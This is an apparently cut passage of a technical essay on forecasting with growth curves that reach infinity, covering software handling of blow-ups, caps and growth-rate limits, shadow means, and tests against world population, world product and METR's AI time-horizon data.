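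Stacking keeps the hyperbolic curve because including it would have improved the forecasts, even if neither curve is true. The curve's stacking weight is therefore not the probability that the curve is true, so multiplying that weight by F(t) does not give the probability of a blow-up.

Equal weights are the usual benchmark, and they often beat more elaborate schemes. When Wadsworth and Niemi simulated 3,000 disease outbreaks, a version of stacking that pulled the weights strongly towards equality had the best average scores in most weeks. Equal weights are much harder to defend for growth curves. An exponential and a hyperbolic curve would get 50% each, which means a 25% probability of infinity in year 13. Adding a logistic curve would cut that to 17%, without any new evidence about the hyperbolic curve.

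Past scores are most informative when the models have already made clearly different predictions. In *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, Oshinubi, Covington and colleagues (2026) used 15 years of weekly data on West Nile virus in an Arizona county. The two models without birds forecast mosquito infection worse than a historical baseline did in every year. One combination rule matched the best model's score, apparently by giving that model most of the weight. In the first half of the running example, the two growth curves never differ by more than a factor of about 1.6, so scoring them over those years would give a forecaster much less information.

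## Should infinite values be cut off, and where?

A forecaster who wants a finite mean can limit the hyperbolic curve's value, its growth rate or the dates the forecast covers. The software has often already applied a limit that nobody chose.

### Cuts that software makes unasked

After the blow-up date, the formula usually still returns something. In year 11 of the running example, the base, 1 − t/10, is −0.1, and the result depends on the exponent:

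| Exponent | B | Result in year 11 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −10 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 100 |
| −2.5 | 0.4 | about −316i, an imaginary number, in Python; "not a number" in NumPy, Python's main numerical library |

A complex number of this kind turned up in the curve behind *AI 2027*.

The exponent −2 is the most dangerous because its results look normal. Suppose the blow-up date is again equally likely to fall anywhere between year 8 and year 18. In year 13, the formula gives 144 for a path that blew up in year 12 but only 2.6 for one that blew up in year 8, so the fastest paths get the lowest values. More than half of the blown-up paths are below the exponential curve's 25.8.

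"Not a number" also distorts counts, because most programming languages return false when asked whether it is greater than an ordinary number. With B back at 0.4 and a 10% weight on the hyperbolic curve, y has a 5.9% chance of being above 1,000 in year 13. Paths that have already reached infinity account for 5 percentage points of that. If they are stored as "not a number", a program that counts the draws above 1,000 will leave them out and report 0.9%.

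Simulations that move forward in fixed steps have the accidental cap described earlier. At each step, the program multiplies the current growth by the length of the step, adds the gain and repeats. For the hyperbolic curve that should reach infinity in year 10, this gives:

| Steps per year | Value in year 10 | Date on which the value becomes too large to store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | year 29 |
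| 10 | 1,760 | year 12.3 |
| 100 | 160,000 | year 10.27 |

With one step a year, the program keeps returning finite numbers for 18 years after year 10. If the curve has a weight of 10%, the mean in year 10 is 15 with one step size, 187 with another and about 16,000 with a third, with nothing else changed.

### Invalid values in Stan

Statistical programs can also remove blow-ups while they fit a curve. Stan, for example, tries parameter values and keeps or rejects them based on their probability. According to Stan's guide, an error at this stage has the same effect as a log probability of minus infinity, so the program rejects the values that caused it.

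For past data this is correct, because a curve that reached infinity in year 4 can't explain a finite observation in year 5. But suppose the same part of the program also computes the forecast up to year 13, and raises an error unless every value is a positive number. Stan will then reject every hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity by year 13, so the fitted model will give F(13) = 0 whatever the data are.

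The guide warns against imposing limits by rejection, because the prior probabilities of the remaining parameter values no longer add up to one and the forecaster usually doesn't know how much is missing. A related software guide, *rejection sampling*, adds that the simulator and the fitted model no longer match if the rule for discarding simulated data depends on the parameters.

Forecasts in a Stan program normally belong in a separate block that runs after the program has accepted a set of parameter values (a draw). According to an answer on the Stan forum, *Getting overflow (nans) in genearted quantities*, an error in this block stops it for that draw. Anything not yet computed stays "not a number", and the program moves on to the next draw without reporting an error. If the code computes the hyperbolic forecast first and it causes an error, the exponential forecast for that draw is lost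 too.

An older page of the Stan manual, *7.12 Reject statements*, describes rejections in this block as fatal, so the same code might halt in one version and silently lose its most extreme draws in another.

### Capping each value

The simplest deliberate cut is a cap, which replaces any value above a chosen limit, including infinity, with the limit. In year 13, with a weight of 1% on the hyperbolic curve, blown-up paths have a probability of 0.5%. They add 5,000 to the mean if the cap is a million, and 5 million if it is a billion. The exponential curve contributes about 26 in both cases.

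The capped mean is therefore roughly

w × F(t) × cap

and tells the reader little except which cap the forecaster chose. Two forecasters who disagree tenfold about the weight but use the same cap will publish means that differ about tenfold. If they agree on the weight but use these two caps, their means will differ a thousandfold.

The cap has less influence in years before any path can have blown up. In year 8, only the paths that are about to blow up cause a problem. When the tail index B is below 1, their capped mean grows like cap^(1−B), so raising the cap tenfold multiplies the tail's contribution by about 4 in the running example, and by about 2.8 with the estimate of B for world product.

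The cap need not be a sharp corner. Ord suggests subtracting a term that is negligible at first and grows until it stops the growth:

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

The curve then levels off where f(A) equals K. This shape is more natural, but it hardly changes the mean. Growth is so fast near the date when the original curve reaches infinity that the new curve reaches its ceiling almost immediately, so a forecast for a few years later is nearly the same as with a sharp cap.

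Some uses of a cap are harmless. To test his fitting method, Roodman simulated economic histories and stopped each one when world product reached $100 trillion or after 25,000 years. He wanted to know how accurately the method recovers B from a history like the real one, which ended at about $74 trillion, so it didn't matter what the simulated economies would have done later.

### Discarding the paths that blow up

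Discarding blown-up draws and averaging the rest changes the curves' weights, although it avoids the invented number that a cap would put into the average. The table shows the hyperbolic curve's share of the remaining draws if it starts with a weight of 60%.

| Year of the forecast | Share of hyperbolic paths discarded | Hyperbolic curve's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 60% |
| 13 | 50% | 43% |
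| 16 | 80% | 23% |
| 18 | 100% | 0% |

All four forecasts are made today, so the forecaster learns nothing from one row to the next. If the quantity is still finite when year 13 arrives, the forecaster can rightly drop the curves that reach infinity by then and lower the hyperbolic curve's weight, but doing so today would rule out a future that is still possible.

Discarding also doesn't guarantee a finite mean, because the paths that are about to blow up remain.

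If the program drops every path that contains an invalid entry, it also distorts the forecast for earlier years. In a forecast that runs to year 18, every hyperbolic path contains such an entry, so the program would remove them all, including their valid values for year 5. With a weight of 10%, the 99% quantile for year 5 would fall from 7.6 to the exponential curve's 3.5.

Discarding simulated paths makes sense when they contradict something already known. In the same test of his method, Roodman left out simulated histories that ended lower than they began, because both methods he was comparing tended to fail on them. The real economy grew, so those paths did not resemble the history he wanted to imitate. A forecaster who discards future paths has to report their combined probability beside the result, as in the two-part forecast described earlier.

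### Limiting the growth rate

A forecaster can let the hyperbolic curve accelerate until its growth rate reaches a maximum, then continue it as an exponential at that rate. In the example with a blow-up in year 10, if the maximum is 2.5 a year, the curve switches in year 9, at a value of 316. Four more years at that rate multiply it by e^10, or about 22,000, which gives 7 million in year 13. If the maximum is 5 a year, the curve switches at year 9.5 and reaches 71 billion in year 13.

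At a growth rate of 2.5 a year, the economy doubles every 3.3 months, and at 5 a year it doubles every 1.7 months. There seems to be little basis for choosing between these limits for an economy that has never come near either, yet the results differ by a factor of 10,000. Even raising the limit from 2.5 to 2.75 multiplies the value in year 13 by 2.7.

For a limit of g a year and a date t after the switch, the curve is

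y = (4g)^2.5 × e^(g(t − 10) + 2.5)

The limit appears in the exponent, multiplied by the number of years since the old blow-up date, so an error in it matters more in longer forecasts. An error in a cap changes the mean only in proportion.

If the forecaster gives the limit a lognormal distribution, the mean is infinite again after year 10, as it is for any exponential curve with a lognormal growth rate.

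### A feedback loop that takes time

Ord's argument gives a reason for such limits. In his model, an AI system helps to build a better successor, which builds a better one still, and each round takes time. But in the differential equation behind a hyperbolic curve, every gain feeds back into growth instantly.

Write A_n for the level after n rounds, and let each round add an amount that depends on the current level:

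A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to a finite starting level, so the total is finite however fast f increases. With f(A) = A², the differential equation gives a hyperbolic curve, whereas rounds of fixed length give a double exponential.

To reach infinity by a certain date, the process has to fit infinitely many rounds into the time before that date. Ord cites an example from Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers running on computers that they keep making faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings fit into four years.

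Ord proves that a process blows up if and only if the lengths of its rounds add up to a finite time and its gains add up to infinity. If the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length is infinite, so the process never blows up, even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If round n lasts 1/n^1.01 instead, the total length is finite, and a gain of only 1/n in round n is enough for a blow-up.

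Doubling times also fall when every round takes a year but multiplies the level by more than the round before, so falling doubling times are not a sign of an approaching blow-up.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main stage of training an AI model takes months. Some improvements to the software around a model take seconds, but Ord expects those to run out quickly if nothing else improves.

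This is a good argument against a literal infinity, but it does little to make the mean useful. The simulation above, with one step a year, is mathematically the same as a feedback loop whose rounds each last a year. It gives 643 in year 13. If each round lasts a tenth of a year, about five weeks, the value in year 13 has more than 3,000 digits. That value is finite, but a forecaster who gave its curve a weight of only one in a billion would still get a useless mean.

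A limit on the growth rate needs a second assumption, that each round improves the level by at most a fixed proportion. If that proportion is k and the shortest possible round lasts T, the growth rate can't exceed log(1 + k)/T. Doubling in every round of 3.3 months gives the limit of 2.5 a year used above. Ord finds it quite plausible that growth speeds up while rounds get shorter, settles into a faster exponential when they can shrink no further, and finally levels off.

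Ord proposes that AI companies might have to report the length of a round, since so much depends on it. These reports would give the forecaster evidence about the limit, but the forecaster can't tell from today's shortest round how short a future one could be.

### Ending the forecast early

A forecaster can leave the curve unchanged and end the forecast before the earliest date on which the curve might reach infinity. If that date could fall anywhere between year 8 and year 18, a forecast that ends in year 7 has a finite mean without any cap. The forecast needs to leave some margin before year 8 because the mean climbs very steeply just before then.

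If there is no firm earliest date for a blow-up, the forecaster has to choose a tolerable probability of one. With the lognormal uncertainty used earlier, F(t) reaches 0.1% at year 3.6 and 1% at year 4.6. Making the tolerance ten times stricter shortens the forecast by only one year, so the exact tolerance matters much less than the exact cap. The mean is still formally infinite, but the quantiles up to 99% are finite and don't depend on what happens after a blow-up.

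Ending the forecast early may leave it too short to answer the question. Roodman's median blow-up date for world product is 2047, with a margin of error that reaches down to 2031. A forecast that stopped in 2031 would cover only about five years from the end of 2026, and it could leave out the very rapid growth whose possibility is the main reason to use a hyperbolic curve. Ending early is still better than silently discarding paths, because readers can see where the forecast stops.

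### What physical limits can tell a forecaster

The best reason to cut off infinite values is that some quantities are known to have finite limits. No war or epidemic can kill more people than are alive, and no economy on Earth can use more energy than the planet receives or has stored. A forecast that gives any probability to infinite output is inconsistent with these limits. Leaving out a cap because its exact position is uncertain amounts to setting it at infinity, which is certainly wrong.

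But a forecaster can know that a limit exists without knowing where it is. Ord lists several possible ceilings for AI, including the training data, the type of algorithm, the type of chip and the energy available. They could lie far apart. He notes that the Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy. If the ceiling were proportional to the number of stars in use, a cap based on the whole galaxy would be 200 billion times higher than one based on a single star, and the capped mean would rise by nearly the same factor. Ord adds that growth beyond the solar system would be slow, which favours the lower cap for any near date. Still, a forecaster may be far surer of next decade's growth than of any of these ceilings.

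The forecaster also has to decide what happens at the limit. A cap assumes the quantity rises to a high level and stays there, but Roodman built a model in which it collapses. He started with a simulated economy that grows explosively by reinvesting its output in people, machines, skills and technology. He then added natural resources, which production uses up and which renew by 0.1% a year.

At first, the growing stock of resources made the explosion happen about 1,000 years earlier. But as output shot up, it consumed resources far faster than they could recover, and output fell to almost nothing. Roodman hopes this is unrealistic, partly because the simulated people do not change their behaviour as resources run out. The simulation does show that equations that produce explosive growth in the past can also lead to a collapse.

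If blown-up paths collapsed to zero, the quantiles would change as well as the mean. Quantiles do not depend on whether those paths go to infinity or level off far above the others. In year 13, with a 10% weight on the hyperbolic curve, a collapse would move 5% of the probability from the top of the distribution to the bottom. The 95% quantile would drop from infinity to 25.8, and the 5% quantile would drop from 25.8 to zero. With a 60% weight, the median would also fall, from 53 to 25.8.

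Crossing dates are less affected by a collapse. If a path passes 1,000 in year 12 and then collapses, its crossing date is still year 12. The probability of a crossing by each date therefore stays the same as long as the collapse comes after the crossing.

### The shadow mean

*On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) develops a method for quantities with an upper bound that everyone can agree on. When all the recorded values lie far below the bound, they can look exactly like draws from a distribution with an infinite mean. The true mean must be finite, but it depends on a part of the tail that nobody has observed.

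Their method stretches the scale so that the bound moves to infinity. If y lies between a lower limit L and an upper bound H, the new variable is

z = L − H × log((H − y)/(H − L))

When y is small compared with H, z is almost the same as y. At half of the bound, z is about 0.69H, at 99% it is about 4.6H, and at the bound it is infinite. The statistician fits a heavy-tailed distribution to z, which may well have an infinite mean, and then converts the result back to the original scale. Every value of y is below H, so the mean of y is finite. Taleb and Cirillo call it the shadow mean because it isn't directly visible in the data.

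Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the method to pandemic deaths, with a bound of 7.7 billion, the world's population at the time. They had already used it for war deaths in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). With a minimum of 145,000 deaths, the method gave a standard deviation of 308 million, three times the figure calculated directly from the data. Historical records can badly understate how widely outcomes may vary, even when the bound is certain.

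The physicist Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, objects that the stretching formula is arbitrary. Many other formulas also leave ordinary values alone and respect the bound, and they give different means. Corral kept the tail index at 0.617, the pandemic estimate, and calculated the average number of deaths in epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people:

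| How the tail ends | Average deaths |
|---|---|
| Taleb and Cirillo's formula | 25.7 million |
| Three variants of that formula | 3.8, 11.4 and 20.0 million |
| Sharp cut at the world's population, with the rest rescaled | 17.9 million |
| Gradual decline on a scale of the whole population | 16.0 million |
| Gradual decline on a scale of a tenth of the population | 6.5 million |
| Gradual decline on a scale of a hundredth of the population | 2.6 million |

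The averages differ by a factor of ten even though the tail index and the world's population are the same throughout. Taleb and Cirillo also discuss capping every value at the world's population, which would give an average of about 30 million.

Corral also found that the original formula concentrates probability just below the bound, as if epidemics that kill nearly everyone were more likely than slightly smaller ones. This explains why the formula gives a higher mean than the sharp cut, although Taleb and Cirillo had expected the opposite when the tail index is below 1. He concludes that calculating such averages is pointless and that people should measure the risk in other ways.

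That seems too strong for epidemics. An average somewhere between 3 and 30 million deaths is vague, but it is enough to show that the risk is large. The method is less useful for growth forecasts. A path that has already reached infinity has an infinite z, which converts back to exactly H. In year 13, with a weight of 1% and a bound of a million, such paths add 5,000 to the mean, the same as under an ordinary cap. The smooth formula only affects the paths that are still finite, and the result still depends on a bound that nobody knows for economic output or AI.

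### Changing the cut tenfold

A forecaster can check whether the choice of cap changes the conclusion by trying caps ten times higher and ten times lower. The table does this for a cap in year 13, with a 1% weight on the hyperbolic curve.

| Summary | Cap of 1 million | Cap of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5,100 | 50,000 |
| 99.9% quantile | 1 million | 10 million |
| Median | 25.8 | 25.8 |
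| Probability of being above 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The median and the probability pass the test, so the forecaster can publish them without defending a particular cap. The mean and the 99.9% quantile fail because they depend on the cap, so the forecast should include them only if it also states the cap and the reason for choosing it.

The amount the mean changes when the cap is raised also shows why it depends on the cap. If a cap ten times higher makes the mean almost ten times higher, paths that have already reached infinity dominate the mean. If the mean rises by a factor of 10^(1−B), where B is the tail index, the cause is a heavy tail of paths that are still finite. Corral's gradual declines fit this second pattern, since a scale ten times larger multiplies the average by about 2.5, close to the 2.4 that a tail index of 0.617 implies.

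Tenfold is a convenient minimum range, and the forecaster should use a wider one if the plausible limits are further apart. Corral's comparison is a reason to vary the shape of the cut as well, even when its position is certain. For a limit on the growth rate, much smaller changes reveal the problem. A tenfold increase in that limit, from 2.5 to 25 a year, would raise the hyperbolic curve's value in year 13 from 7 million to a 39-digit number.

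When only one question about the mean matters, such as whether it is above 100, the forecaster can calculate the cap at which the answer changes. In year 13, with a weight of 1%, the mean is above 100 for any cap higher than about 13,500. The forecaster then only has to judge whether the quantity could plausibly reach 13,500 times its starting value, rather than where growth would stop.

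## How much weight can the data give to the curve that reaches infinity?

In the running example, the forecaster simply chose the weight on the hyperbolic curve. Evidence can change that weight. With two candidates, the rule is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under the hyperbolic curve / probability of the data under the exponential curve)

If the hyperbolic curve starts with a weight of 20%, its odds are 1 to 4. Data that are four times as probable under that curve as under the alternative raise its weight to 50%. If the data are equally probable under both, the weight stays at 20% no matter how many observations there are.

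### World population and 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a hyperbolic curve by least squares. They got

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. B is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so doubling the population roughly doubles its growth rate. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%, and the blow-up date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The figure 2026.87 covers about four days in mid-November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of the 13th was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

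In October 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The formula's prediction passed 8.3 billion in 2004 and reached about 1.9 trillion a month before the blow-up date.

The curve did well for a long time after 1960. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to that date, the population was above the curve. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the curve began to lose accuracy around 1993. By the middle of 2023, the formula gave 54 billion people, while the World Bank's count was 8.06 billion.

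The growth rate diverged from the curve much earlier than the population did. On the curve, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity, which gives 1.7% in 1968, 2.1% in late 1979 and 3% in 1994. The real growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020, as Roodman points out. From 1980 on, the curve's growth rate was therefore higher than any the world had ever had. A forecaster who compared only population levels would have seen nothing wrong in 1990, because the unusually fast growth of the 1960s had put the population ahead of the curve, and the population took years to fall behind.

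The forecast extended the data by only 4% in calendar years, so von Foerster and colleagues thought it was fairly safe. But under the formula, the population doubles about five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and infinitely many times in the 68 years after that.

They also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the evidence of their own time. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. These margins are calculated as if the formula were right and measure only how precisely the data fix its constants, so the fact that they shrink doesn't show that the forecast was getting closer to the truth.

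A more recent fit casts doubt even on that. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) finds that one curve fits the population from 10,000 BCE to 1700 and a much faster one fits it from 1700 to 2000. The first reaches infinity in the year 3130 and the second in 2030, so someone fitting the first curve in 1700 would have put the blow-up 1,100 years later than someone fitting the second in 2000. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels, which no one could have predicted from earlier population figures.

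Cohen says the curve failed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula does leave this out, but the 1960 paper discusses it at length and proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep families to just above two children. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster was writing tongue in cheek, to urge people to act before the planet's limits forced them to. So von Foerster and his co-authors probably gave almost no weight to the curve literally reaching infinity, even though it fitted 2,000 years of data to within 7%.

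### Kremer's estimate

Michael Kremer estimated a B of 1.22 from population data running from a million years ago to 1960. As Roodman describes it, Kremer took the average growth rate between each pair of neighbouring observations and estimated how it depended on the population, rather than fitting the curve itself. This method doesn't require a blow-up date. With a B of 1.22, doubling the population multiplies its growth rate by about 2.3.

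Ending the data in 1960 leaves out almost all of the evidence against the curve, because fertility began falling worldwide soon afterwards. The estimate is good evidence that growth sped up as the population rose, but it can't show whether that would continue.

Roodman also objects that Kremer's method adds one random error to each interval, whether it lasts five years or a thousand, and ignores how a shock early in the interval affects later growth. In Roodman's test on simulated histories, described earlier, Kremer's method gave estimates of B with a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.05 for Roodman's own. Roodman acknowledges that the test was bound to favour his method because the simulated histories came from his model.

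### World product since 10,000 BCE

Roodman's model of gross world product lets shocks accumulate. Informally, it is

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

where δ is a constant rate of depreciation or appreciation. Each shock changes the level of output, which then changes later growth. A plague that reduces output also delays the inventions that a larger economy would have produced. Roodman fitted the model to a series that rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019. This gave the B of 0.55 used earlier, with a standard error of 0.05.

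He then charted the percentiles of 10,000 simulated paths from 10,000 BCE. The real economy stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. In a smaller set of 20 paths, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others still had not by 5000 CE. The median year of explosion was 1527.

When Roodman started the calculation from the known output of 2019, the median explosion date moved to 2047, the estimate quoted earlier. Its margin of 16 years is a 95% range. The model put the chance of never exploding at about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped the shocks would make an explosion possible but not inevitable.

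That figure estimates F(t), not the weight w. Roodman notes that the simulations account for the randomness of history and uncertainty in the parameters, but not for uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure. A forecaster who gives the model a weight of 5% should therefore still give the explosion a probability of only about 5%.

Roodman's checks are further evidence on how much weight the curve should get. For each of 14 dates, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated forward to that date and found the percentile of actual output among the simulations. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th. The probability of three in a row above the 90th, anywhere among 14 evenly spread percentiles, is about 1%.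 The four observations since 1990 were all at low percentiles.

The low recent values count against an early blow-up. Without shocks or depreciation, the growth rate on a hyperbolic curve is 1/(B × years left before the blow-up). For a blow-up in 2047, the rate would be 6.5% in 2019 and 9% at the end of 2026. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by less than 4% a year on average.

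Roodman nevertheless gives a reason from economic theory to keep some weight on the hyperbola. If all inputs to production, including technology, grow through reinvestment of output, steady growth essentially never occurs, and the economy either shrinks or explodes. The standard models produce steady growth because economists assume some input grows steadily. That input is usually population, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at about 1.7%.

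This argument makes the exponential curve look less natural than its familiarity suggests. It doesn't show that the hyperbola will continue, since an economy can also slow down. Two centuries of steady growth per person in the US are evidence for the exponential curve, whether or not economists can explain that growth well.

### The time horizons of AI systems

The data on AI are far more precise than estimates of ancient populations, but they cover only a few years. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 Bayesian reanalysis, tested several growth curves on METR's records of which systems completed which tasks.

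The analysis uses a method from educational testing. Each AI system has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a person needs, plus a random amount, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. The analysis assumes that ability follows a particular curve over the systems' release dates. Because difficulty rises with the logarithm of time, a straight line for ability means exponential growth in the time horizon.

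The four main curves for ability were a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. The quadratic and the best-fitting power law both make the time horizon grow superexponentially, but neither reaches infinity in finite time.

All four fitted about equally well. Their total logarithmic scores for predicting left-out data differed by at most about 6 points, and by about 3 points when the analysis included older systems. Their forecasts differed much more. The table shows when the 50% time horizon reaches one month and 125 years of human work, with 95% intervals in brackets.

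| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The true intervals should be wider because the analysis treats the human completion times as exactly known. It concludes "Your priors rule here", meaning that the choice between the curves depends mainly on prior beliefs.

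The reanalysis also tried a fifth curve, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the prior, the distribution assumed before looking at the data. This means the data were about equally probable under all the blow-up dates that were likely under the prior. A forecaster who uses this curve therefore has to rely on judgement for F(t) and for most of w.

### A hyperbola that seemed to fit better

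In 2025, after METR published its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, an online forum post reported that hyperbolic curves fitted the time horizons better than an exponential. With B = 1, the hyperbola's mean squared error was a third of the exponential's, and its blow-up date was only months away.

Another forum member checked the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola by minimising errors in the time horizons, but fitted the exponential by minimising errors in their logarithms. It then compared the two curves by their errors in the time horizons. Fitting logarithms gives a 20% miss on a task of a few seconds the same importance as a 20% miss on a task of two hours, so the exponential had larger errors for the newest systems. The exponential had the smaller error when the forum member fitted both curves to the time horizons, and again when both used logarithms. The original author agreed and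 corrected the post.

Even without this mistake, the fits would not have settled the date. They gave a different one for each value of B:

| B | Blow-up date |
|---|---|
| 1 | November 2025 |
| 1/2 | May 2026 |
| 1/3 | November 2026 |
| 1/4 | May 2027 |
| 1/5 | December 2027 |

The hyperbola's fit improved as B fell, until B reached about 1/40. At that value, doubling the time horizon raises its growth rate by less than 2%, so the curve is almost exponential. The post excluded values below 1/3 for other reasons, including an assumption that the time horizon should reach infinity within a few months of reaching one month. That assumption did more than the data to make infinity look close.

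### An S-curve and its ceiling

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading systems, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. It puts the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

This comparison has the same flaw as the one for the hyperbola. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the time horizons, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of those horizons, so measuring error in the time horizons favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable. They also say that the data alone can't rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau, and that they mainly want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

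Later measurements have exceeded the ceiling of the simple S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 was released two months after the inflection point, and METR originally estimated its time horizon at a little over two hours, so the ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. In March 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

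Ge and colleagues also fitted a more complex model that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language models and one for the training that teaches them to reason step by step. The second curve has its inflection point in June 2026, and the combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. After that, the predicted growth slows unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives. Data that end in 2025 contain almost no evidence about whether one will.

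### When the measurements run out

The measurements are least reliable where the curves differ most. In March 2026, METR's collection had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR says its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, mostly because the estimates depend so much on which tasks are in the collection. Without the publicly available tasks, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to just over 7.

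A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its performance improves. METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which was better than its real record. Its estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks, so it could drop more steeply as tasks got longer.

A time horizon of 12 hours four months after November 2025 is strong evidence against the first date in the hyperbola's table. But if a system's true time horizon were a year, or infinite, tasks of at most 30 hours could show only that it was very long. To learn much more about the later dates, METR would need much longer tasks, and people would have to spend days or weeks doing each one to time it.

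### When time passes without a blow-up

A forecaster can also learn from the fact that the quantity is still finite. At time t, the forecaster can discard the paths that would have blown up by then, which would have been wrong in advance. If the other candidates can't reach infinity, this leaves the hyperbolic curve with w(1 − F) out of a total of 1 − wF, so its new weight is

w(1 − F)/(1 − wF)

With a weight of 20% and F = 0.5, this is 0.10/0.90, or 11%. Equivalently, the forecaster multiplies the odds by 1 − F.

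The table applies this to the running example, with the blow-up date equally likely to fall anywhere between year 8 and year 18. The last column gives the probability of a blow-up within the following year.

| Still finite in | F(t) | Weight, starting from 20% | Blow-up in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 8 | 0% | 20% | 2.0% |
| Year 10 | 20% | 17% | 2.1% |
| Year 13 | 50% | 11% | 2.2% |
| Year 16 | 80% | 5% | 2.4% |
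| Year 17 | 90% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Year 18 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

By year 17 the curve's weight has fallen by a factor of eight, but the chance of a blow-up in the next year has risen slightly. The curve has become less credible, but if it is right, the blow-up must now be very close, which more than offsets the lower weight.

The absence of an explosion is weak evidence against the curve until F(t), the curve's probability of an explosion by year t, is large. If a bell curve describes the uncertainty around Roodman's 2047, the chance of an explosion by the end of 2026 is less than 1%, even if the curve is right. Reaching that date without one would lower a weight of 20% to 19.9%. The weight would fall to 11% if there were still no explosion by 2047, and to 0.6% by 2063. A forecaster also shouldn't count the years before 2019 as evidence, because Roodman's estimate already uses those data.

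The predicted date for world population to reach infinity was 13 November 2026, with a symmetrical margin of error, so F was about 50% on that day. By the survival rule alone, someone who began with a weight of 20% on a population blow-up should still give it 11%. That is far too high, because the rule considers only whether the population is finite and ignores its size.

### Why the level is stronger evidence

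Suppose the true blow-up date were 2032, the late end of von Foerster's margin. With the other constants unchanged, the formula would give about 21 billion people in the middle of 2023, more than 2.5 times the actual number. On a logarithmic scale, that error is over ten times the 7% by which the curve typically missed the data up to 1958. So a forecaster could have rejected the curve in 2023, nine years before that blow-up date.

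This evidence builds up quickly in the running example. In the version with a fixed blow-up date in year 10, suppose that measurements scatter around the true curve by about 30% (a standard deviation of 0.3 in the logarithm) and that these errors follow a bell curve. If one measurement falls exactly on the exponential curve, it is e^(d²/0.18) times as probable under that curve as under the one that reaches infinity, where d is the difference between the logarithms of the two curves.

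| Year of the measurement | Hyperbolic value divided by exponential value | Times more probable under the exponential | Hyperbolic weight, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.1 | 18% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 6% |
| 6 | 2.2 | 32 | 0.8% |
| 7 | 3.5 | 6,800 | 0.004% |

Survival provides no evidence before year 10, because F is zero until then. One measurement in year 7 practically eliminates the curve, while one in year 3 barely changes its weight. Measurement errors with heavier tails would make the last figures less extreme, but a single late measurement would still provide as much evidence as many early ones.

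The measurement eliminates the hyperbolic curve this decisively only because the blow-up date is fixed. If the blow-up could come later, some hyperbolic curves would remain plausible. For example, one that blows up in year 13.9 has the same value in year 7 as the exponential curve. The measurement would then rule out early blow-up dates but leave much of the weight on late ones.

### How refitting keeps the curve alive

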